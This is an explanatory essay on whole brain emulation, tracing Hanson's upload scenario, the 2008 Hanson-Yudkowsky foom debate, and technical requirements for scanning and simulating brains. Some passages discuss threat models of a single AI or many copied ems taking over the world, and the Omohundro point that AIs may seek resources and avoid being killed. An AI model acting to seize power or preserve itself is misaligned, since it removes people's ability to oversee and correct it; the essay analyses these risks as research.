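# Whole brain emulation as a scenario for future AI, and why it was analysed without other machine intelligences

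## What is whole brain emulation, and how did it enter the debate about AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making machine intelligence by copying an existing mind. Researchers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and how they interact, and then run the model. If this worked, the model would think, talk and work much as that person does. Nobody has done this for the brain of a human or any other mammal. The idea has still long been part of arguments about AI, because it could produce human-level software without anyone understanding how human-level thinking works.

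Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has done more than anyone to work out how whole brain emulation would change the world. In 2008 he brought the idea into a public argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, over whether a single AI might abruptly take over the world. Hanson assumed for the argument that emulations existed but no other machine intelligence did, and his opponents questioned that assumption almost at once.

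### Emulation and simulation

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, though many people use the terms interchangeably. They follow a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

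Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

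This difference matters a lot for any argument about the economy, because an employer who hires an emulated engineer wants her to solve problems she was never recorded solving.

The definition lets the modeller choose the level of detail, and neuroscientists do not yet know which level would be enough to capture a person's memory and character. A model can therefore qualify as an emulation and still be a bad one. Zanichelli and colleagues judge faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain. By convention, they call a model "whole" if it has at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, whether a worm's or a human's. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a model could lack more than eight billion of them and still count as whole.

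### Hanson's uploads

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, called a running emulation an "upload". He started from the possibility that AI is very hard, in which case computers might match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Suppose that by then neuroscientists could model small units of the brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours, so a good enough model of each kind ought to exist, even if it is hard to find. Technicians could then take a brain apart, identify every unit, its state and its connections, and assemble the corresponding model in a computer. The model should behave like the original person, though its builders might not know how the brain is organised at any larger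 scale.

Hanson compared whole brain emulation to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding what it does, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Building AI from scratch is more like writing a new program to do the same job.

He counted a model as successful if it showed the same general behaviour as the brain, and he left aside whether it would feel anything. He noted that it would act as though it did, and that many people would believe it. A model that matched only the brain's outward behaviour would be a simulation in the 2025 sense, but his method copies the causes of that behaviour unit by unit, so his uploads also meet the stricter definition.

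"If Uploads Come First" is a conditional scenario, as its title indicates. It analyses what would follow if certain assumptions held. Most of the essay concerns uploads' ability to copy themselves, which Hanson expected to produce a population explosion and falling wages. He also remarked that the scenario seemed rather likely as scenarios go, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

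### The 2008 debate and its vocabulary

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, from June to December 2008, most intensively from mid-November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a selection of the comments. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on making powerful AI safe.

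"Foom", or "hard takeoff", was the debaters' informal term for a very fast rise of one AI system or project from little power to overwhelming power. Hanson doubted that it would happen, but he set out the case for it as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves just by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets better at that work, so its growth accelerates. Whatever grows faster must eventually come out ahead, however far behind it starts. If the advantage in growth were large enough, one computer might go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

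Yudkowsky argued in reply that if an AI puts much of its thinking into becoming a better thinker, its progress will be flat below some threshold of ability and steep above it. He credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called it an "intelligence explosion".

In 2008, both men called the AI in this argument "hand-coded". A broader term, which also appears in their comment threads, is de novo AI, meaning machine intelligence that people design or train without copying any individual brain. It includes the systems that AI companies train today, which nobody writes by hand in the way "hand-coded" suggests.

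On 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", a long account of how emulations might arrive and who would profit. He called them "bots" in the post and suggested "ems" in the comments. Yudkowsky accepted the new word, though he wondered what had been wrong with "uploads", and Hanson has used "em" ever since. Two guest posts appeared the same day. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the first successful project could set emulated copies of its own engineers to work on better emulations, and so extend its lead over everyone else. James Miller, an economist, expected the first emulation to be slow and very expensive, which would give the world years of notice and might start a race between governments.

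Two other terms concern what happens after a machine intelligence becomes powerful. The first is friendliness, which Hanson and Yudkowsky initially used in different senses. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and he wrote as if an "unfriendly" innovation were one that allowed such dominance. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe a machine's ultimate goals and its final behaviour. In his sense, a mind more powerful than all others could be perfectly friendly if it neither killed people nor ordered them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. In the sense they settled on, a friendly machine intelligence is one whose goals are good for people.

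Bostrom's term "singleton" means a single decision-making power with no effective rival anywhere in the world. Yudkowsky's examples ranged from a superintelligence that alone possessed advanced nanotechnology to a federal world government with its own army, so a singleton need not be a machine, arise quickly or be bad. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would hope for emulated people to form a singleton by setting up a shared constitutional system under majority control.

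### What the two sides agreed on

Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008 in which Hanson listed seven points on which the two seemed to agree. Four were about machine intelligence. Its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and it already deserved thought. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would come in the next few decades. There were at least two feasible approaches, coding it directly by hand and emulating real human brains. Some people should be working on friendliness. The other three points were about how to argue. People should ignore the silly things many say about machine intelligence rather than believe the opposite, respect mathematics and deep insights over trend-fitting and crude analogy, and treat long-run history as only suggestive.

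Hanson expected emulation to succeed first and Yudkowsky expected hand-coding to, but they disagreed only modestly about this. They disagreed much more about the likelihood of foom, in which a single hand-coded AI suddenly and without warning goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

The first number is Hanson's own estimate, while the second is his reading of Yudkowsky's view. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the number and objects only to being credited with the idea. Neither number was calculated from a model, and both concern a narrow event in which a single system, built by hand, rises without warning. Hanson gave that event a 1% chance but still expected machine intelligence to transform the world very fast.

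Hanson still thought the danger was worth studying. In a live debate in June 2011, he said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it. He complained that other disruptive scenarios, including emulation, got too little attention because Yudkowsky's made such a good story.

The two probabilities reflected a dispute about method. Hanson had worked for nine years as a computer researcher, but on this question he relied mainly on concepts from the study of economic growth, which many scholars had tested on many cases. He thought Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested. Yudkowsky replied elsewhere in the exchange that past growth rates came from human brains running at human speed, so one could not simply extend them to a world in which the brains had changed. No experiment available in 2008 could settle this, so both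 men argued from cases.

### Why emulation mattered to the dispute

Hanson's first case was Douglas Engelbart, who led a team in the 1960s that built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. The team explicitly planned to use better tools to make still better tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, even though its plan sounds like the start of a foom. Yudkowsky was unmoved because he saw the mouse as a very small change compared with a new kind of mind.

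Emulation avoided that objection. An em would be a new kind of mind, at least in the sense of being a human-level intelligence that runs on a computer, and its owners could copy it and speed it up. Hanson also wrote that emulation was the AI scenario he understood best, so he asked whether the first group to build an em could take over the world, and whether anyone would need to worry about friendliness in that event. He thought not, because rivals would be close behind and technical knowledge would leak. If he was right, fast, copyable, human-level minds are not enough to produce a takeover, and the case for foom has to rest on something specific to de novo AI.

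Yudkowsky answered, in comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, that ems were not really AI. He put them in the "modified-human family", with human drives and brains that are hard to rewrite. On this view, an orderly arrival of ems would be rather weak evidence about a machine that can redesign itself. Shulman, by contrast, argued that ems could still produce a takeover through the sheer number of copies with the same aims.

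The test could therefore weaken Hanson's position more than Yudkowsky's. Showing that ems would not take over would leave Yudkowsky's main argument mostly intact, because it depends on an AI redesigning itself. Evidence that ems would take over would count much more heavily against Hanson, since a human-level de novo AI would also be software that its owners could copy and run fast.

### After 2008

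Yudkowsky and Hanson met again for a live debate on 29 June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. This counted as a win for Hanson, but the drop of twenty in the number of people taking a side was a clearer result. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific.

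The 2013 volume added a transcript of that event, a summary of the dispute by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky on how an intelligence explosion might unfold. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short guide to the exchange, also notes a further post by Hanson in 2014. In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book of more than 500 pages on the work, cities and family life of a society of emulations. The takeover question was no longer the main subject by then, but he kept the central assumption that ems arrive in a world that has not learned to build general AI any other way.

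## What has to be true for the scenario to happen?

Hanson's scenario needs an em that keeps most of one person's memories and skills and can do everything that some human job requires. This falls between the extremes in the ranking of possible kinds of success in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. The lowest is a bare parts list of the brain, and the highest is a model that is conscious and is the same person as the original.

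Whole brain emulation requires five things. Brain function has to divide into small units that affect each other in limited ways. Researchers have to find a good enough model of each type of unit. They have to scan a whole brain for its units, their states and their connections. Computers have to be able to run the resulting model. The model also needs a real or virtual body. Hanson also claimed that emulation doesn't require much understanding of how the brain thinks, and people have argued about that more than about any of the five requirements.

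### Porting a program that nobody understands

The claim comes from Hanson's 1994 comparison with porting software. Suppose a company wants to move a payroll program from the 1970s to a new machine, and everyone who wrote it has retired. The engineers need a complete copy of the code, and they need to know exactly what each instruction in its language does so they can make the new machine do the same. They don't need to know how the program calculates overtime. If they get every instruction right, the new machine will produce the same overtime figures as the old one, including any mistakes.

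In a brain, the units and their connections correspond to a program's code, and the rules for how each type of unit responds to its neighbours correspond to the programming language. An emulator therefore needs a very large database of units and connections, and a fairly short list of rules.

Emulating a brain is harder than this comparison suggests. A programming language comes with a manual, whereas neuroscientists have to work out the brain's rules by experimenting on living cells. Engineers also design computers so that what a program does depends only on its instructions, not on the electrical details of the hardware. Brains evolved without any such requirement. Even for computers, Sandberg and Bostrom point out, an emulator can reproduce a calculation without modelling the old machine's circuits, but may need a detailed simulation of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.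 Brain emulation might also require that level of physical detail.

### Does the brain divide into units?

Hanson expected suitable units to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because small disturbances don't normally disrupt a brain's functioning. This argument is fairly safe, but it doesn't establish how small the units are. It would still hold if the largest workable unit were a single molecule, in which case nobody could run the model.

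The scenario therefore needs a stronger premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds when a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details. Physicists can simulate a laser accurately without following each atom, but they cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid. In the brain, the separation might come at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. A simulation could then replace all the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how strongly it responds and how that strength changes.

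If someone showed that the brain has no cut-off below which finer detail stops mattering, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Experimenters have found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events sometimes have large effects. This need not rule out emulation, because an emulation only has to stay within the range of things the person might have done, given the same random noise. Researchers can test whether there is a cut-off by emulating a small piece of tissue at several resolutions and checking which versions still compute what the real tissue computes.

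Whole brain emulation requires the brain to be computable, and some neuroscientists deny that it is. Gizmodo's *You'll Probably Never Upload Your Mind Into a Computer* quotes Miguel Nicolelis, who told a scientific meeting in Boston that the brain is not computable and that no engineering can reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom, who list computability among their assumptions, say that a clear example of a mental ability that no computer could have in principle would refute it. A long run of otherwise inexplicable failures would be weaker evidence against it. They give little weight to the idea that the brain relies on quantum computing, because estimates suggest that the necessary quantum states would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate.

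### Can anyone model the units?

Neuroscientists have named some thirty types of neuron, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) cite an estimate that there may be as many as 10,000. Each type needs its own model. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says that a single neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters, which describe such things as its membrane, its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through) and its synapses. Experimental data often cannot determine all of these, and several incompatible sets of values may fit equally well. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise reported that different mixtures of ion-channel strengths could produce the same activity in a neuron, but the range of mixtures that worked was narrow enough that modellers still had to fit every value fairly precisely.

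Learning makes this harder. An em whose synapses never changed could not form new memories, like a patient with severe amnesia, and would be useless in almost any job. Biologists have identified about 200 chemicals that are involved in changing synapses. Published models range from a single rule, under which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, to simulations of more than thirty interacting substances. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a handful of variables per synapse would probably cover most of what experimenters had observed, but they had no firm estimate. An em with a slightly wrong learning rule might seem fine in its first conversation and then fail to learn its job.

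Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave and so affect mood, attention and learning. Biologists knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find around fifty more signalling chemicals. They thought an emulation would very likely need the undiscovered ones too, but rated the added difficulty as minor because these would resemble the known ones. That seems optimistic, since in the same roadmap they call it a sizeable challenge to build quantitative models of what all these chemicals do.

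This premise would fail if the best models of single cells kept making wrong predictions about those cells no matter how much data the models were given. This has not happened, but for most cell types nobody has yet collected enough data to test it.

### Can a scan find what the models need?

The experts at the 2007 workshop broadly agreed that a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can come close to this in small samples, but a whole human brain is far larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which is a billion terabytes or more. Scanning at this scale would take a lot of money and time, and the images would still leave out some information, which is a problem in principle.

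An electron micrograph shows where the synapses are, and an expert can usually tell from a synapse's shape whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. A synapse's strength is much harder to determine. Many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack a receptor needed to respond normally, yet they look just like working ones in micrographs. Sandberg and Bostrom took this as a sign that structure alone would not be enough and that a scan would have to detect the receptor. They called getting a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of whole brain emulation.

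It is still unsolved. As of late 2025, according to Schons, no connectome had molecular labels. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can show finer detail, may supply them. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, which discusses one plan of this kind, says that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that fluorescent tags cannot distinguish enough of the proteins in cell membranes.

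The worm *C. elegans* gives some idea of how much a wiring diagram leaves out. Biologists have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed recordings of how those neurons respond, and Schons describes the behaviour of today's digital worms as limited and often inaccurate. Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons, which agreed with what biologists know of the real circuits for feeding and grooming. Wiring seems to account for much of the fly's behaviour, though matching a few reflex-like circuits is much less than capturing what one particular fly has learned.

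Most proposed scanning methods also destroy the brain without recording its electrical activity. These methods could never work if memory and character depended on that activity, but evidence suggests that both survive its interruption. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in water so cold that their brain activity stopped for a while, and were still themselves afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an em to lose only its memories from shortly before the scan.

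They also suggest testing the scanning premise directly by training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. If careful attempts kept failing, and the models of the individual cells were known to be good, the scans would most likely be missing whatever stores a memory.

### How much computing would it take?

The answer depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of abstract modules, as classic AI did. Level 2 treats it as a network of connected regions, and level 11 follows quantum interactions between molecules. They give full estimates for most of the levels between, for a human brain running at normal speed:

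| Level | What the model keeps track of | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ as printed, 10¹⁹ when multiplied out |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
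| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The estimate for level 4 is easy to work through. Take 10¹¹ neurons, a rounded-up count for a human brain. Give each of them 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁵. The exact timing of spikes may matter to within about a millisecond, so the computer updates every synapse 1,000 times a second. Each update takes about ten operations, an operation being one step of arithmetic:

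10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 10 operations = 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The roadmap gives 10¹⁸, but its own inputs imply 10¹⁹. The error matters little, because Sandberg and Bostrom offer all these numbers as rough orders of magnitude. Storing 10¹⁵ synapses at eight bytes each would take 8,000 terabytes.

Level 5 needs about a thousand times more computing power. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the computer has to update everything ten times as often. It must also solve equations for the voltage and currents in each small compartment of each neuron, which takes about 1,000 operations per update instead of ten. With 10¹⁵ compartments, the total is 10²² operations per second.

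When the organisers informally polled the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought coarser models might do, and two others thought at least the early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. These views put the required computing power anywhere from below 10¹⁹ operations per second to 10²⁷ or more, a factor of over a hundred million. Until that range is narrowed, one can't say much about when computers will be fast enough.

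In 1994, to illustrate how small and fast an upload's brain might be, Hanson assumed that 10¹⁵ instructions per second would run a brain at normal speed, which corresponds to level 3. Fiala thought that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual. If so, Hanson's number was too low by a factor of about 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is close to level 4, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Their definition of a *minimal* emulation allows neurons to be points with no internal structure, so a more faithful one would need more computing resources.

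Besides raw speed, the hardware has to pass data between chips quickly. A group led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University ran a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 120 times slower than real time because the chips spent so long exchanging data. The group used an MRI scan of Feng's brain to guide the model's connections, but MRI is much too coarse to show individual synapses, so the experiment tested the hardware and did not come close to emulating his brain.

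The hardware premise fails if an emulation has to model the brain in too much detail. If level 6 is needed, an em would be very expensive for a long time. Level 10 would need 10²⁴ times as much computing power as level 4, which is more than any foreseeable machine could provide.

### A body and somewhere to be

Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide. He expected the same of an upload that reproduced most of the brain correctly but got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. He thought that very crude fingers and eyes or ears would be enough for some uploads to find life worth living and to earn a living, for example by writing novels or doing mathematics.

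This looks like the easiest of the five premises. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would need several hundred trillion operations per second, well under a thousandth of what emulating the brain would need even at level 4. A body's chemistry involves only 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, and their levels mostly change no faster than once a second. But the spinal cord learns too, so an em with a generic one might be more or less paralysed for months of its own time while the two adapted to each other. Scanning the original cord along with the brain would probably avoid this and add only about 13.5 million neurons.

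The premise would be false if a person's normal behaviour depended on such fine detail in the rest of the body that engineers had to emulate most of it cell by cell. People who survive spinal injuries remain the same people, which is some evidence that behaviour doesn't depend on the body this closely.

### How much understanding is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Hanson that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding the whole system, but they think some understanding is necessary. Researchers need theories to work out which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena, such as sleep or memory, to check whether the model is working.

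Understanding also trades off against computing power. Coarse levels take little computing power to run, but someone has to know what a group of neurons is doing before replacing it with a summary. Fine levels demand less insight, because scientists understand basic mechanics far better than they understand the cortex. A team that understands little therefore has to start with a lot of detail, which takes vastly more computing power.

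Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected the first successful project to be of this kind. Its engineers would buy as much fidelity as they could afford until they had an em they could talk to. They would then try many shortcuts, checking each time that the em stayed sane. He expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, but further savings to become hard to find quite soon. His account of how ems would reach the market depends on these savings, since few employers would hire an em that cost more than a person.

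In the comments below the post, Yudkowsky found this much harder to believe than emulation itself. He compared it to claiming that one could emulate a whole bird and then make it several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it worked. He thought that anyone who understood the brain's software well enough to do that could write an AI from scratch, and that a technique able to make ems a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be powerful enough to upgrade them.

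Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first version that would probably have more fidelity than it needed. He thought this was consistent with the roadmap, and it broadly is. Sandberg and Bostrom say that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, since nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. The two participants who thought emulation might have to begin at level 8 or 9 expected mature versions to run at level 4 or 5. By the roadmap's figures, moving from level 8 to level 5 cuts the computing by a factor of 100,000.

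One such saving has already been made. The standard biophysical model of a neuron, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich produced a model that takes 13 and reproduces at least as many of the firing patterns that biologists observe. He analysed the mathematics of the older model and kept only what shaped its behaviour. If engineers could also treat each neuron as a single point instead of thousands of compartments, they would cut the computation by another three or four orders of magnitude. But there is evidence that a neuron's branches do some computing of their own, which might rule this out.

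Savings like Izhikevich's require an understanding of cells. His model doesn't explain how people plan or speak, and nobody could use it to write an AI from scratch, so Yudkowsky's inference seems too quick for this kind of shortcut. It seems much stronger for deeper ones, such as replacing a whole patch of cortex with a compact program that does the same job, because somebody probably has to know what the job is. Hanson's prediction that the easy savings would soon run out fits this distinction quite well.

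The weaker part of Hanson's plan is the check that the em stays sane. Sandberg and Bostrom say engineers could probably leave out the growth of new neurons if an emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days, because that growth takes more than a week to have any effect. An em built with that kind of shortcut would pass an afternoon's interview but might be ruined by the end of the year. To be safe, the engineers would have to run long trials of every combination of shortcuts on what is in effect a person. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was describing torture and murder. Hanson answered that he saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing em.

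Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain's algorithms might inform AI, is more sceptical. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) distinguishes two routes to an em. One is to reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out what computations it performs and then building a model that performs them. The other is to copy the low-level parts without that understanding and hope that the rest follows. Byrnes doesn't expect the second route to work. He associates it with Hanson, but says he may have misunderstood Hanson's view.

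Some of Sandberg and Bostrom's own evidence supports Byrnes's pessimism. They report that chemical processes inside a neuron also compute, on timescales from less than a millisecond to weeks, and that long-term learning involves changes in which genes are active. The more of these processes matter, the more an engineer needs to know what they are for before simplifying them. But nobody has tried to copy even an insect's brain with good molecular data, so Byrnes's pessimism is untested.

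If he is right, emulation may still be possible, but Hanson's scenario becomes less likely. Researchers who understood the brain's algorithms well enough to build an em could probably use them to build neuromorphic AI without copying anyone's brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. Ems would then be unlikely to arrive in a world with no other machine intelligence.

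## How does an emulated brain differ from AI built from scratch and from other routes?

Emulation is one of five routes to superintelligence that Nick Bostrom describes in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the book, lists the five routes as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human thinking, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom saw the number of routes as a reason to expect that somebody would eventually succeed through one of them.

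Three of the five routes start from living people, and Bostrom expected less of these. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, which sets out the book's argument in diagrams, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, while biological enhancement might produce a weak form of it. Smarter or better-organised researchers could also develop AI or emulation sooner. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom welcomed human enhancement even though it would bring machine intelligence sooner, because more competent people would then oversee its arrival. None of these routes looks like foom; a child with enhanced genes, for example, would need about twenty years to become a researcher and could not be copied.

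AI and emulation differ in how closely their builders copy the brain. In a passage quoted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), Bostrom compares two older technologies. Birds were proof that heavy things can fly, but the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. People first mastered fire by copying fires they found in nature. He did not know whether machine intelligence would be more like flight or fire. Emulation, which he calls "barefaced plagiarism", takes copying to its limit.

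Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and AI designed without drawing on biology. Its builders borrow mechanisms from brains without reproducing any particular brain. For example, if neuroscientists worked out how the brain stores a new memory, a programmer could use the same method in her own software. The software might learn as well as a person does, but it would not have any particular person's memories. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude em. The first ems might also be distorted. They might be recognisably human without being a copy of anyone in particular, or good at some human tasks and alien in other ways.

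### Emulation and de novo AI side by side

The table compares emulation with two kinds of AI built from scratch. The first is the hand-coded AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008. The second is the large language model, a program trained to predict text, which is the basis of today's leading AI systems.

| | Emulation | Hand-coded AI | Large language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the design comes from | One person's brain | Programmers' theory of intelligence | An engineered network, filled in by training on human output |
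| What its makers understand | Cells and synapses, but little about thought | The whole design, at least in principle | The training method, but little about the result |
| What it wants at the start | Whatever the scanned person wanted | Whatever the programmers wrote, on purpose or by mistake | Tendencies learned from imitating people, then adjusted by further training |
| How easily it can change | Easy to edit, hard to improve | Easy, if the code is clear | Easy to retrain, hard to edit precisely |
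| Copying and speed | Exact copies of a very large file, probably slow at first | Exact copies, speed unknown | Exact copies of a much smaller file, already fast |
| What limits progress | Data about real brains | Insight | Computing power, training data and better methods |
| Warning | Emulated worms, insects and mice | Possibly none | A series of weaker models |

The three differ least in how easily they can be copied, though that row looks the most alarming. Anyone who has one working em, hand-coded AI or language model can run as many copies as the hardware allows. An em would be much larger than a language model, however. The roadmap estimated that a brain modelled at the level of single neurons and synapses would take up 8,000 terabytes. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3 needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 57,000 times less. Over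 a ten-gigabit connection, sending the model to another country would take about two minutes, and sending the em would take about 74 days. The largest language models are bigger than this one, and engineers might learn to compress an em. Still, an early em would be hard to smuggle out of a building and could not easily escape on its own.

Copying a brain, like porting a program, can succeed without anyone knowing why the copy works. An essay in The New Atlantis argues that even a perfect model of a brain would not by itself explain the mind. Bostrom thought this lack of understanding was a drawback, and compared the brain-inspired route to passing an exam by copying from a classmate. He preferred a mathematical approach that works from first principles, because it would probably force the programmers to understand their creation. Ideally, he wanted developers to be able to prove theorems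 about how a system would behave as it grew more capable.

The makers of an em could not prove anything of the kind, but they would have information that the makers of a de novo AI would lack. They could look at the scanned person's career and any criminal record, and talk to former colleagues.

Those references are useful because an em starts with its original's goals. Bostrom thought that ems would at least be more likely than other machine intelligences to have human-like motivations. An AI built from scratch might care only about making paperclips or finding digits of pi. To show how unusual human minds are, he wrote that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, are virtual clones when compared with all the minds that could exist.

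A human-like em could compete for power just as a machine with alien motives might, though it would probably do different things with that power. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions a suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that advanced AIs would tend to share certain intermediate goals, such as getting resources and not being killed, whatever they ultimately wanted. People want these things too, and so would ems. Bostrom wrote that human-like motives might or might not be reassuring, depending on one's view of human nature.

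### What holds each route back, and who would notice

Hand-coding an AI depends on someone having the right ideas, which nobody can schedule, while emulation depends much more on measurement. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They estimate that reconstructing one neuron's wiring cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. They project that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would bring a human connectome down to the order of $100 billion. Mapping the wiring alone would still be one of the most expensive scientific projects ever.

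A project of this size is hard to hide, and it would probably follow visible successes with smaller animals. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has over a thousand times as many as a mouse. Governments and rival firms would have years of warning that human emulation was coming, or at least that somebody was attempting it.

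But the warning would mostly be about inputs. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* observed that technology nearly always improves smoothly, but that emulation might be an exception because its makers would in effect be stealing a finished technology. The commenter imagined an advanced civilisation that kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby. People could get steadily better at picking locks for decades without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it when they opened the door. Emulation could arrive in the same way. An emulated mouse can't do accounting, and neither can an almost correct emulation of an accountant that can't form memories, but the first fully working one could do whatever the scanned accountant did.

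How abruptly emulation arrives depends on which technology is ready last. The reading group's summary divides emulation into scanning, translation (turning the scans into a working model) and simulation, and notes that Bostrom thought the order affected how much warning people would get. If fast enough computers come last, the first ems will be slow and very expensive, and everyone will be able to see the price falling. If translation comes last, data centres will already have powerful computers when somebody gets the cell models right. The successful project could then run many ems at once, perhaps faster than real time. Late scanning would have a similar effect on the number of ems, but the scanning machines would be easy to notice.

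Progress toward hand-coded AI is harder to observe than progress toward emulation. If the missing ingredient is an idea, a small team could find it without building anything that would show up in satellite images or financial accounts. Yudkowsky's foom depends on this kind of unnoticed arrival much more than Hanson's scenario does. Today's language models have arrived publicly, because each generation has been useful enough to sell and people have been able to try weaker versions before stronger ones. This gives people warning of the general direction, but not of which model will be the first to cross some dangerous threshold.

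### Was Hanson's scenario about AI at all?

How easily a mind can be changed matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom uses the term "seed AI" for a modest AI that becomes an impressive one by improving its own architecture. Hand-coded AI suits this role because people wrote its source code, which the AI could in principle read, understand and rewrite. An em has about 10¹⁵ synapses and no documentation. Its owners could change any number in its file in a second, but neither they nor the em would know which change would make it smarter.

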